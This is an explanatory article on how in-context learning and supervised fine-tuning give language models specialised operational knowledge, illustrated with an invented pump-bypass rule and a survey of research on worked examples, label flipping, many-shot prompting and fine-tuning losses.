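# In-context learning and fine-tuning as ways to give language models specialised operational knowledge, and how reliable they are

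## Operational knowledge and two ways to supply it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After training on very large collections of writing, it can summarise a contract, write software or explain how a centrifugal pump works. It usually cannot tell an operator how to slow down a particular pump in a particular plant, because the plant wrote that rule for itself. Operational knowledge means the facts, rules, procedures and exceptions needed to do a particular job correctly. Knowledge injection means giving an already trained model knowledge that it lacks. The two main methods are in-context learning, which places the knowledge in the text the model receives with each request, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which changes the model itself by training it further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs.

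### What a trained model contains and lacks

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models. At each position the model computes how probable every possible next token is. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial for power engineers, treat the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token. For a text of n tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, that gives

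$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that the model uses to compute these probabilities from the earlier tokens. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. Afterwards the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. The context window is the text that the model can use as it generates new text, and Anthropic compares it to working memory.

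The formula allows two ways to supply new knowledge. One is to change the weights, which changes the function p, and the other is to change the tokens that come before the answer. Neither change guarantees a correct answer. As Rojas and colleagues point out, next-token prediction does not enforce physical or operational correctness, and a model writes a wrong value as fluently as a right one.

A model's weights lack private knowledge because the developer never had the documents, and they lack new knowledge because training stops at some date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a training cutoff of June 2026, so a procedure that a plant revised in July was already missing from the weights at release.

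The evidence on rare knowledge is less clear. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) lists forgetting among the causes of factual error, since a model can fail to retain a fact from its training data, especially one that appears only a few times. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the expected adjustment a fact makes to the weights is proportional to how often the fact occurs, and that later adjustments from more common material frequently overwrite it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) complicates this account for frontier models. It finds that the models had stored facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from the most-viewed fifth, but had more trouble recalling the rare ones. So a hint in the prompt might be enough to bring out an obscure public fact, but it will not bring out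 a plant's own rule, and most maintenance manuals are far less public than even an obscure Wikipedia page.

Rojas and colleagues list operating procedures, market rules and equipment manuals among the things that a model's weights do not reliably hold. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, shows that a model can lack specialised knowledge almost entirely. Its 1,899 tasks depend on 500 documents, which experts wrote using knowledge they had invented, altered or taken from narrow specialist sources. The model tested without the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

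### Four kinds of operational knowledge

The invented example that runs through the whole text is a rule for slowing down a pump:

> If the pump's outlet pressure exceeds 6 bar, open the bypass before reducing speed. Otherwise, reduce speed first. During a filter change, call the supervisor and never open the bypass.

The bypass is a side pipe that lets fluid flow around part of the system. This short rule combines several kinds of knowledge. The 6 bar limit is a fact. The right action depends on the pressure and on whether a filter change is under way, so the text also contains a conditional rule with an exception. Opening the bypass and then reducing speed is a two-step procedure in which the order matters. The text leaves out judgement, such as that of an experienced operator who sees the gauge touch 6.1 bar and waits a few seconds before believing it, but could not say exactly why.

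Dou and colleagues sort their material in a similar way, into domain knowledge, rule systems, procedures, and patterns that the model has to discover in data. With the documents in the prompt, the ten models they tested solved an average of 17.2% of all tasks and 11.8% of those that required finding a pattern. The more telling comparison is within law, where every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying explicit legal provisions. The models did much worse on tasks that called for legal advice in a messy situation, by more than 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max. These were models of late 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between types of task are still a reason to ask which kind of knowledge a result concerns before applying it to another kind.

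When expert judgement has never been written down, there is no text to give the model, whichever method is used. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes the expertise behind industrial automation as fragmented and costly. *Expert Mind* (2026), a paper on the energy sector, states that procedure manuals and even shadowing programmes capture only the explicit part of what experts know.

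Records of what experts did may help where experts cannot fully explain what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on mathematics tutoring. They showed GPT-4o conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, with replies by novice and expert tutors, and had it write out the steps behind the experts' replies. The resulting guide led to better replies than a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with expert tutors. This held both when GPT-4o followed the guides and when human novices did, with roughly 90 novices in each group. The result is limited evidence about operating a pump, partly because GPT-4o also scored the replies, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check. The paper's analysis also suggests that the derived guide captured mainly how experts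 phrase a reply, whereas a pump operator needs to know things such as when to distrust a gauge.

### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Philosophers have long distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. This difference can be measured in language models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 could explain how to compare two decimals digit by digit, and could correctly compare 9.90 with 9.11 as a teaching example, but did not reliably make such comparisons when they were the task.

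*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the full procedure in the prompt, so a missing procedure could not explain their errors. Each prompt wrote out every step of a simple calculation, such as adding two earlier results and then dividing by a third, and asked for the final number. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Two of the models scored close to zero at every length and pull the averages down, but even Kimi-K2.5, with about 1.1 trillion weights, lost more than 55 percentage points. The pump rule has two steps, so this difficulty hardly affects it, but a full start-up sequence could have dozens.

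A model can also do a task correctly without explaining it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which the later sentences of a text had to mirror the earlier ones. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, showing that it had grasped the structure, but still missed by one word in two of three pairs. Llama 405B copied the earlier sentences in reverse order, with no explicit reasoning, and got full marks. A model's explanation of the pump rule, or its lack of one, is therefore poor evidence of whether it will apply the rule.

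### The pump rule as instruction, examples and training pairs

An engineer can paste the rule's three sentences into the prompt unchanged, as a written instruction. The instruction states the limit and the exception, but the model has to work out what they imply for the case at hand. Here, "reduce speed first" implies that the bypass comes second.

The same engineer could instead show some solved cases. A worked example is a sample case together with its correct answer, and sometimes the steps that lead to it. Few-shot prompting is in-context learning from a small number of worked examples placed before the question. With three of them, the prompt might read:

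> Outlet pressure 7.2 bar. Action: open the bypass, then reduce speed.
> Outlet pressure 4.5 bar. Action: reduce speed, then open the bypass.
> Outlet pressure 6.4 bar. Action: open the bypass, then reduce speed.
> Outlet pressure 5.8 bar. Action:

For SFT, the engineer would turn the cases into training pairs:

| Input | Desired output |
|---|---|
| The outlet pressure is 7.2 bar. How should the operator slow the pump? | Open the bypass, then reduce speed. |
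| The outlet pressure is 4.5 bar. How should the operator slow the pump? | Reduce speed, then open the bypass. |
| The outlet pressure is 6.4 bar. How should the operator slow the pump? | Open the bypass, then reduce speed. |

Training adjusts the weights to make the desired outputs more probable given their inputs. Afterwards, the prompt needs to contain only the new case. Three pairs would be far too few in practice. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, mention finance projects that fine-tuned models on 10,000, about 50,000 and 136,000 samples. The project with about 50,000 samples used LoRA, a technique that trains a small addition to the weights.

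Fine-tuning has also become less accessible than in-context learning. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, and the Claude API does not currently offer fine-tuning, according to Anthropic's glossary. Anyone can still write a prompt for these companies' models. Increasingly, the models people fine-tune are ones whose weights they can download.

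Worked examples have advantages over instructions. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), an early paper on GPT-3, recommends them where a task needs an unusual format or is easier to show than to describe. Examples can also correct for words that have a different meaning within an organisation. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) describe a company's internal service that still has the name of an open-source project but no longer behaves like it. Their theory implies that enough informative examples can outweigh a misleading label, provided that the prompt uses the label consistently and the model learned the underlying task in pretraining.

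But the three pump examples fit a limit of 5 bar as well as one of 6 bar, and a 5 bar limit would give the wrong action at 5.8 bar. The answers also alternate. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* warns that a model processes the examples in a prompt as a whole and may continue them as a sequence. A model that merely continued the alternation would get the 5.8 bar case right for a reason unrelated to pressure.

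The filter change is the more serious omission. None of the examples mentions one, so they agree perfectly with a rule that has no such exception. *Instruction Induction* (2022) has a neat miniature of the problem: from "The coffee is too hot" and the answer "The, too, hot", a reader could infer either "write the words containing the letter T" or "write the three-letter words". The paper reports that five examples usually settled such ambiguities in its tasks. More examples help only if some of them separate the candidate rules, though. Tong and colleagues make the condition precise. In their model, the evidence for the right task grows with each example as long as the two tasks differ in the distribution of examples they produce,

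$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{X,Y \mid t_1} \parallel P_{X,Y \mid t_2}) > 0,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions lie. Suppose that every pump example comes from normal running. The rule with the filter exception and the rule without it then produce identical examples, the divergence is zero, and a thousand further cases would add no evidence for the exception.

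Training pairs drawn from the same cases also lack a filter change. For both methods, the remedy is to add one to the cases or to state the exception in words. A single added case, such as a filter change at 7 bar with the answer "leave the bypass closed and call the supervisor", doesn't show whether the exception holds at 4 bar. The written instruction does, because it includes the word "never".

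### Where retrieval fits

A plant has thousands of rules, so the relevant ones have to be selected for the prompt. Retrieval does this by finding relevant passages in a document store and adding them to the prompt. In the version that Ovadia and colleagues describe, a separate model converts each document and the question into lists of numbers, and the documents whose numbers best match the question's are selected. The system then gives the language model these documents together with the question, without changing the model's weights.

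For that reason Ovadia and colleagues class retrieval as a form of in-context learning, and Rojas and colleagues treat it as a prompting method. Usage varies. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define in-context learning by its worked examples and make the instruction optional, while Dou and colleagues want a separate term, "context learning", for acquiring new knowledge from long documents. Song and colleagues treat retrieval and prompt design as separate approaches, arguing that a prompt without retrieval mostly draws on what the model already contains. That division doesn't clearly cover an engineer who types the pump rule into the prompt by hand. The wider sense is more useful here, so in-context learning means any use of information or examples in the prompt with the weights unchanged, and retrieval is one way of selecting them.

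The selection step can itself fail. If the manual gives the 6 bar rule in its chapter on operation and the filter exception in its chapter on maintenance, a search for "outlet pressure" may return only the first chapter, and the model will not receive the exception. This is less of a problem for small collections, which can fit in full in a large context window. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for each of its current models, or about 3.5 million characters of English, which is enough for both chapters and many other manuals.

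### Three questions about the result

However the model is given the rule, an engineer needs to know three things. The first is whether the model acquires the knowledge, so that it can state the 6 bar limit or act on it at all. The second is whether it applies the knowledge in the right cases, keeping the bypass closed during a filter change but not on ordinary days when the pressure is high. The third is whether it does so every time, including when an operator words the same situation differently.

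Researchers' definitions do not always keep these apart. Ovadia and colleagues say that a model knows a fact if it answers questions about it accurately and consistently. Their formula is much less strict. Under it, a model has some knowledge of a set of multiple-choice questions once its accuracy exceeds 1/L, the rate of random guessing among L options. A model that chose correctly between "bypass first" and "speed first" in 55% of cases would pass, but it would be too unreliable for any plant to use. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. According to Anthropic's glossary, this can happen even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output. A single correct answer at 5.8 bar is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

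## What a model learns from worked examples in its prompt

A model computes whatever it gets from the three pump cases while it processes the prompt, and it has to repeat that computation for the next request. Researchers have traced parts of this computation inside small and mid-sized models, and have changed the examples to see how the answers change. They still disagree about whether a model learns something new from the examples or only selects something it already learned in training.

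### How earlier cases reach the answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises that state layer by layer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the revision of token i in layer l as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

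The term m comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The terms a come from K attention heads, which are the only components that move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token up to position i, then computes the weighted sum of their transformed states.

In the pump prompt, the last token is the colon after the fourth "Action". The attention heads add information from the three solved cases and from "5.8 bar" to that colon's state, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final state. If the prompt began with a written instruction, the heads would add information from it in the same way. The model has no separate channels for instructions, examples and questions, so it predicts from the whole prompt at once.

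One well-studied kind of head, the induction head, copies patterns. It attends to the tokens that came straight after earlier occurrences of the current token, and copies information about them to the current position. At the fourth "Action:" it would attend to the words after the three earlier colons, which are "open", "reduce" and "open". That would make both possible beginnings of an answer more likely, but other parts of the model have to compare 5.8 with anything else.

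### Recognising a known task and learning a new rule

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) distinguishes two things a model can do with examples. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and performs it using what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from inputs to answers. Recognition is enough to label film reviews as positive or negative, but not to apply the 6 bar limit, because the plant set that limit itself.

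The distinction grew out of an experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, prompts with 16 worked examples, and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. They fell by 5 to 16 points when the answers were random English words and the model had to generate the answer directly, and by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when the inputs were swapped for unrelated text. The examples seemed to convey mainly what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and what format to use. A model that used the pump cases in this way would learn that an answer consists of two actions in some order, and would choose the order from general engineering knowledge.

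Pan and colleagues found this account incomplete. They compared correct answers, random answers and arbitrary symbols, such as numbers or letters that give no hint of the task, across 16 datasets and models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Accuracy with random answers stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, but accuracy with arbitrary symbols, which a model can use only by learning the mapping, rose with both. With just 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with the symbols as with ordinary labels. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues had used models of 13 billion weights or fewer, where task learning was weak.

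Yang and colleagues later located the two abilities in different attention heads. In Llama 3 8B, with eight examples per prompt, they switched off the 3% of heads most involved in recognition, and the share of outputs that were valid answers fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the top task-learning heads instead lowered accuracy by about 30%; most outputs were still valid answers, but more of them were wrong. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the recognition heads. This fits the pump illustration, because copying supplies the options and separate heads, which attend mainly to the new case, help to choose between them. These results came from classification tasks. When the model wrote film reviews with a given sentiment, adding the output of the task-learning heads helped more than adding that of the recognition heads.

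### Examples that contradict the usual meaning

Flipped answers, unlike random ones, contain a rule that a model can learn. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive", a model that learns from the examples should reverse its own answers. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, scored models against the true labels, so an accuracy well below 50% meant that the model was following the flip. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and no version of GPT-3 dropped much below the accuracy of guessing.

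Their experiment also showed a side effect of instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than the plain PaLM models did, but were worse at following flipped labels. Training that helps a model use examples can also make it rely more on the ordinary meaning of a word.

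Later results have made model size look like only one factor. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even at the largest number of examples tested. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight flipped examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped sentiment labels on a film-review dataset 52.6% of the time, which is about chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels at all, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it must be zero on any two-way task. The accuracies show only that eight examples pulled the model away from its old answers without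 getting it to adopt the new ones.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found more flexibility on tasks that require understanding a given text, where all the models it tested learned flipped labels from examples, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. The type of task evidently matters as well. None of these experiments used a current frontier model.

Examples can also mislead when every answer in them is correct. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, eight examples that all had the same answer. When asked about a case that needed the other answer, the models were right at most 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight examples shared the misleading answer, and 0% when all eight did. In Llama 3.2 1B, the correct answer was nearly always readable from the middle layers,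 but the upper layers then overrode it. So an engineer who pastes in three cases from a day of high pressure, all with the answer "open the bypass, then reduce speed", may get the same answer at 4 bar. Adding a single low-pressure case could make a large difference. Most of Liu's models had no instruction tuning, and putting the prompt in chat format reduced but did not remove the effect in one tuned model.

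### Bayesian inference and gradient descent as explanations

One account treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about which task the prompt comes from. Xie and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and a post by the Stanford AI Lab describes it as "locating" concepts that the model acquired in pretraining. With t standing for a possible task, the prediction is an average over tasks:

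$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid t, \text{prompt})\; p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

A task gains weight if the model assigned it a high probability before the examples and if the task makes those examples likely. This explains why random answers in the examples do little harm. The inputs, the format and the set of possible answers are still evidence for the right task, even when the pairing of inputs and answers is not.

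The pump cases show how much the result depends on the starting preferences. A rule of the form "open the bypass first if the pressure exceeds L" fits all three cases when L is at least 4.5 and below 6.4. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner starts by giving every limit in that range equal probability. The range spans 1.9 bar, and 1.3 bar of it lies below the new pressure of 5.8 bar, so the learner would put a probability of 1.3/1.9, or 68%, on opening the bypass first, which is the wrong answer. If it allows only whole-number limits, 5 and 6 both fit and the odds are even. In both cases the learner would be reasoning perfectly but wouldn't have enough evidence.

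The main objection to this account is that real models do not update as a Bayesian learner would. Krishna Kumar cites work by Falck and colleagues (2024) showing that in-context learning violates Bayesian consistency. Liu describes a case in which the eight examples had varied nonsense answers such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat these as uninformative and return to sensible answers, yet the models put 42–67% of the probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the correct one. This isn't quite decisive, because it is not unreasonable to expect a ninth nonsense answer after eight, and Liu accepts that eight identical answers are strong Bayesian evidence for a task whose answer never changes. A separate limit of the account is that, according to Princeton University lecture slides on the work of Xie and colleagues, models in their simulations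 failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from pretraining. Most models will have seen rules with a pressure limit before, so the pump rule requires a new value within a familiar kind of task.

The rival account says that a transformer carries out something like gradient descent, the standard method for training a model, while it reads the examples. Pan and colleagues trace it to Akyürek, von Oswald, Dai and their co-workers. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model that predicts an answer y as Wx. Start with W at zero and take one step of size η to reduce the squared errors on the examples. The prediction for a new case is then

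$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

Each example contributes its answer to a sum, weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. A simplified attention head computes a sum of this form, so attention could reproduce the effect of a training step without changing any stored weight.

For the pump, let +1 mean "bypass first" and −1 mean "speed first", and measure each pressure relative to the average of the three examples, 6.03 bar. Multiplying each answer by its relative pressure and adding the results gives 3.07. The new case lies 0.23 bar below the average, so the prediction is negative, which means reducing speed first. The prediction is correct, but only because the average happens to lie near the real limit. If the 7.2 bar example were 9.0 bar instead, the average would be 6.63 bar, and the same calculation would give "speed first" at 6.4 bar,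 contradicting one of the examples. A real transformer has many layers and could do better than a single step, but the toy case shows how a rule learned this way can depend on which pressures the engineer happened to write down.

One objection is that the strongest evidence comes from unusual models. As Wei and colleagues point out, the transformers that implemented such algorithms were in simple settings without pretraining on language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, questioned the idea even in that kind of setting. They trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and then gave it examples of functions it had not seen. It tended to choose whichever function from its training best fitted the examples and struggled to learn the new ones, which looks more like selecting a known function than running a general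 learning algorithm.

Researchers have not settled which account is right. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two, finding that in-context learning goes beyond memorised training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. The disagreement matters less to someone who needs a model to apply the 6 bar limit, because on either account three cases are weak evidence of where the limit lies.

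### Using examples to reach facts in the weights

The examples so far have supplied the rule, but examples can also indicate which stored fact the model should recall. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model should continue with "Greece". The prompt doesn't contain that fact or specify that the question is about countries. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual recall and tests where it comes from.

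Researchers trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch on artificial text about 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute, such as country or year of construction. Each passage dealt with one subject, and the filler words before an attribute showed which type was coming. The model could complete such passages, but when the researchers gave it only pairs of subjects and attributes, without the filler, its accuracy was close to zero. It had learned the facts in pretraining but not how to work out from examples which fact was relevant.

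Fine-tuning supplied the missing step. After the researchers trained the model further on lists of pairs covering half of the subjects, it could answer for the other half too. Fine-tuning on lists with one to five filler words between subject and attribute also worked, even though that was too few words to identify the type reliably. In their explanation, the model learned a new way to retrieve facts about the held-out subjects without having to relearn them.

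A simpler, hand-built model shows how this could work. One attention head attends to "Canada" and "Italy" and adds a point to every country. Another attends to "Parthenon" and subtracts a point from every attribute that doesn't belong to the Parthenon. Greece scores 1, Italy and the year the Parthenon was built score 0, and the year the Colosseum was built scores −1. After pretraining, the country head responds only to explicit words for the relation, and fine-tuning teaches it to respond to the example answers instead. In the two-layer model, the researchers also found an internal representation of the attribute type. It became more distinct as they added examples, up to a limit, and replacing it with the representation of another type shifted the output towards that type.

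The experiment's artificial text lacked the lists and tables that are common in ordinary pretraining text, so it does not prove that pretraining is never enough. But if a plant trains its pump data into a model as running prose, a prompt such as "Pump 3, 4 bar. Pump 7," might fail even though the model has learned the limit for pump 7. Fine-tuning on similar lists for some of the pumps might fix the problem for the rest.

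### From a few examples to hundreds

Longer context windows have made it practical to give a model hundreds of examples, which researchers call many-shot prompting. Agarwal and colleagues and Bertsch and colleagues argued for it in 2024. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the resulting performance as competitive with fine-tuning. Liu says Agarwal and colleagues also showed that many examples can overcome a model's biases, though Krishna Kumar reads the same work as finding that smaller models still struggle to reverse the meaning of a label.

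More examples rule out competing rules, and they also give the task-learning part of the model more data to learn from. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested how much this helps on nine formal puzzles, such as deciding whether a path through a maze is valid. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, which was the top of the range tested and far more than most few-shot prompts contain. But accuracy fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the model had to write out its steps. In half the tasks, older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average. The models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, are now old, and the study excluded reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

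Chung and colleagues tested models with and without a reasoning mode, using up to 128 examples that included the steps of each solution as well as the answer. As the number of examples increased, models without a reasoning mode, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, got better at classification, but their results on mathematics became unstable and sometimes worse. Reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B scored 66.18% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.07% with 128, while its chains of reasoning became 24% shorter. With its reasoning mode off, it scored only 65.76% with the same 128 examples. Extra procedural examples therefore seem to help mainly when the model can work through a problem before answering. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew.

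In their results, the best choice of examples also depended on the task. For sorting bank customers' questions into categories, the most useful examples were those most similar to the new question. On mathematics and detective stories, similar examples did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, because two problems can read alike and still need different methods. Similarly, a pump at 7 bar in normal running and a pump at 7 bar during a filter change can read alike but need different procedures, so retrieving the solved case with the closest wording could bring in the wrong one.

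### What the three pump cases determine

An ideal reader of the three solved cases, with no other knowledge of the plant, could conclude this much:

| What the operator needs to know | From the three cases | From the written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Open the bypass and reduce speed, in either order | The same, plus a call to the supervisor |
| What decides the order | Pressure, or simple alternation | Pressure |
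| Pressure limit | From 4.5 to just under 6.4 bar | 6 bar |
| What to do at exactly the limit | Undetermined | Reduce speed first |
| What to do during a filter change | Undetermined | Call the supervisor and keep the bypass closed |
| Wording of the answer | Fixed | Undetermined |

Once the reader has seen the case at 6.4 bar, the one at 7.2 doesn't narrow the range in which the limit could lie. Each new case in the middle of that range halves it, so four such cases would shrink it from 1.9 bar to about 0.12. The written rule states the limit in one digit, and its wording, "exceeds 6 bar", also makes clear that a reading of exactly 6.0 is excluded.

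Examples and instructions therefore do different jobs, and a prompt can include both. It is less clear whether a large number of examples would outweigh the instruction. De Wynter's derivation treats the instruction as one factor in a product that gains another factor with every example, so the instruction's share of the result shrinks towards zero. In the experiments, prompts with instructions made of random words gave results close to those of normal prompts once there were enough examples. But the derivation assumes that the instruction counts for no more than a single example. In the pump case, an instruction never to open the bypass during a filter change should make that action almost impossible, and one factor close to zero can outweigh many ordinary ones. The engineer would have to test whether a given model treats the instruction that way.

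Another reason to include a filter change among the examples, even when the instruction covers it, is that Liu's models behaved as if the answers in the examples were the only ones available. None of the three pump cases has "call the supervisor" as its answer, so one solved filter change would add that answer to the examples.

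## What supervised fine-tuning stores in the weights

Unlike examples in a prompt, supervised fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model's weights. The weights may store the pump rule itself or only a set of memorised answers, depending largely on what the model has to predict during training.

### One training step on a pump question

Let x be the input of a training pair and $y_1$ to $y_m$ the tokens of its desired output. Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, give the standard loss, which for a single pair is

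$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and $y_{<k}$ for the answer tokens before the k-th. An answer token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. Question tokens don't count towards the loss. During training, the model predicts each answer token from the correct earlier ones, even where it would have written something else.

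The training pair for 7.2 bar has the answer "Open the bypass, then reduce speed." If the model, before training, gives "Open" a probability of 20% as the first word, "Reduce" 70% and a third option 10%, the first word adds 1.61 to the loss. The model calculates these probabilities from a score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The slopes are therefore −0.8 for "Open", 0.7 for "Reduce" and 0.1 for the third option. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope. If each score moves by the size of its slope, the probability of "Open" rises from 20% to 50%, and its part of the loss falls to 0.69.

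Training cannot move the scores directly, though. It changes weights, and the same weights also compute the scores for other questions. In the last layer, each score is the product of the final hidden state h with one row of weights. A step of size η on one question therefore changes the scores for another question, with hidden state h′, by

$$\Delta z' = -\eta\,(p - e_y)\,(h \cdot h')$$

where p lists the probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The question about 4.5 bar differs from the one about 7.2 bar in a single number, so the two hidden states may be very similar. If their overlap is 0.9, on a scale where a state's overlap with itself is 1, the same step raises "Open" from 20% to 47% at 4.5 bar, where it is the wrong answer. The training pair for 4.5 bar then pushes the other way. Over many such steps the pushes on whatever the two questions share largely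 cancel, and what remains depends on the pressure.

### Why a low loss does not guarantee a usable rule

In the pump answer, only the first word depends on the pressure. After "Open the bypass, then", almost any model would predict "reduce speed", and the rest of the loss mostly teaches phrasing. *RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of training Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on full reference answers about new entities and events. The model's accuracy on the new material rose from 16.4% to 20.1%, while its average on six unrelated benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 31.8. Applying the loss only to names, dates and other factual phrases, with extra weight on those missing from the model's own answer, raised accuracy to 25.1%, and the average fell only to 53.6.

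A model could reach a perfect loss without learning the rule. If it had memorised "open" for 7.2 and 6.4 bar and "reduce" for 4.5 bar, it would fit all three training pairs, and the sum has no term for 5.8 bar.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) show in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that a model can recite a fact but fail to use it. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, including that Zorvathine, a metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. One question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepted an answer that only repeated the melting rule, but strict grading required the conclusion that the vessel would melt. When training repeated the same statement in two formats, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy. Increasing the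 training from 24 steps to 192 did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

They also trained the 4-billion-weight model on twenty such facts in succession. In 54 cases, the model could no longer correctly answer any question about an earlier fact, yet the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. An engineer who checked only whether the model still gave the pump rule a high probability would have missed the failure.

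### Raw text, question-answer pairs and context distillation

The simplest training target is the manual itself. The model predicts every token of a document d from the tokens before it, as in pretraining. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, write this loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|d|} \log p_\theta(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

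Raw text needs little preparation, but the training loss gives page numbers as much weight as pressure limits, and the model isn't trained to answer operators' questions. Question-answer pairs train it to do this and restrict the loss to the answers, but someone has to write them.

Context distillation uses the model's own behaviour as the target. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes it as training in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the document in its prompt. For a question q, training looks for weights θ that minimise

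$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid d, q)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid q)\big) = \sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y \mid d, q)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid d, q)}{p_\theta(y \mid q)}$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, which stay fixed. The divergence is zero when the student without the document gives every answer the same probability as the teacher with it. Suppose that with the rule in its prompt the model gives "bypass first" 97% at 7.2 bar, and without the rule 20%, with "speed first" making up the rest in both cases. The divergence is then 1.43, and training reduces it by moving the whole distribution, not just one token, towards the teacher's. The student copies the teacher's mistakes too. If the model misreads the filter exception when the manual is in front of it, distillation will store the misreading.

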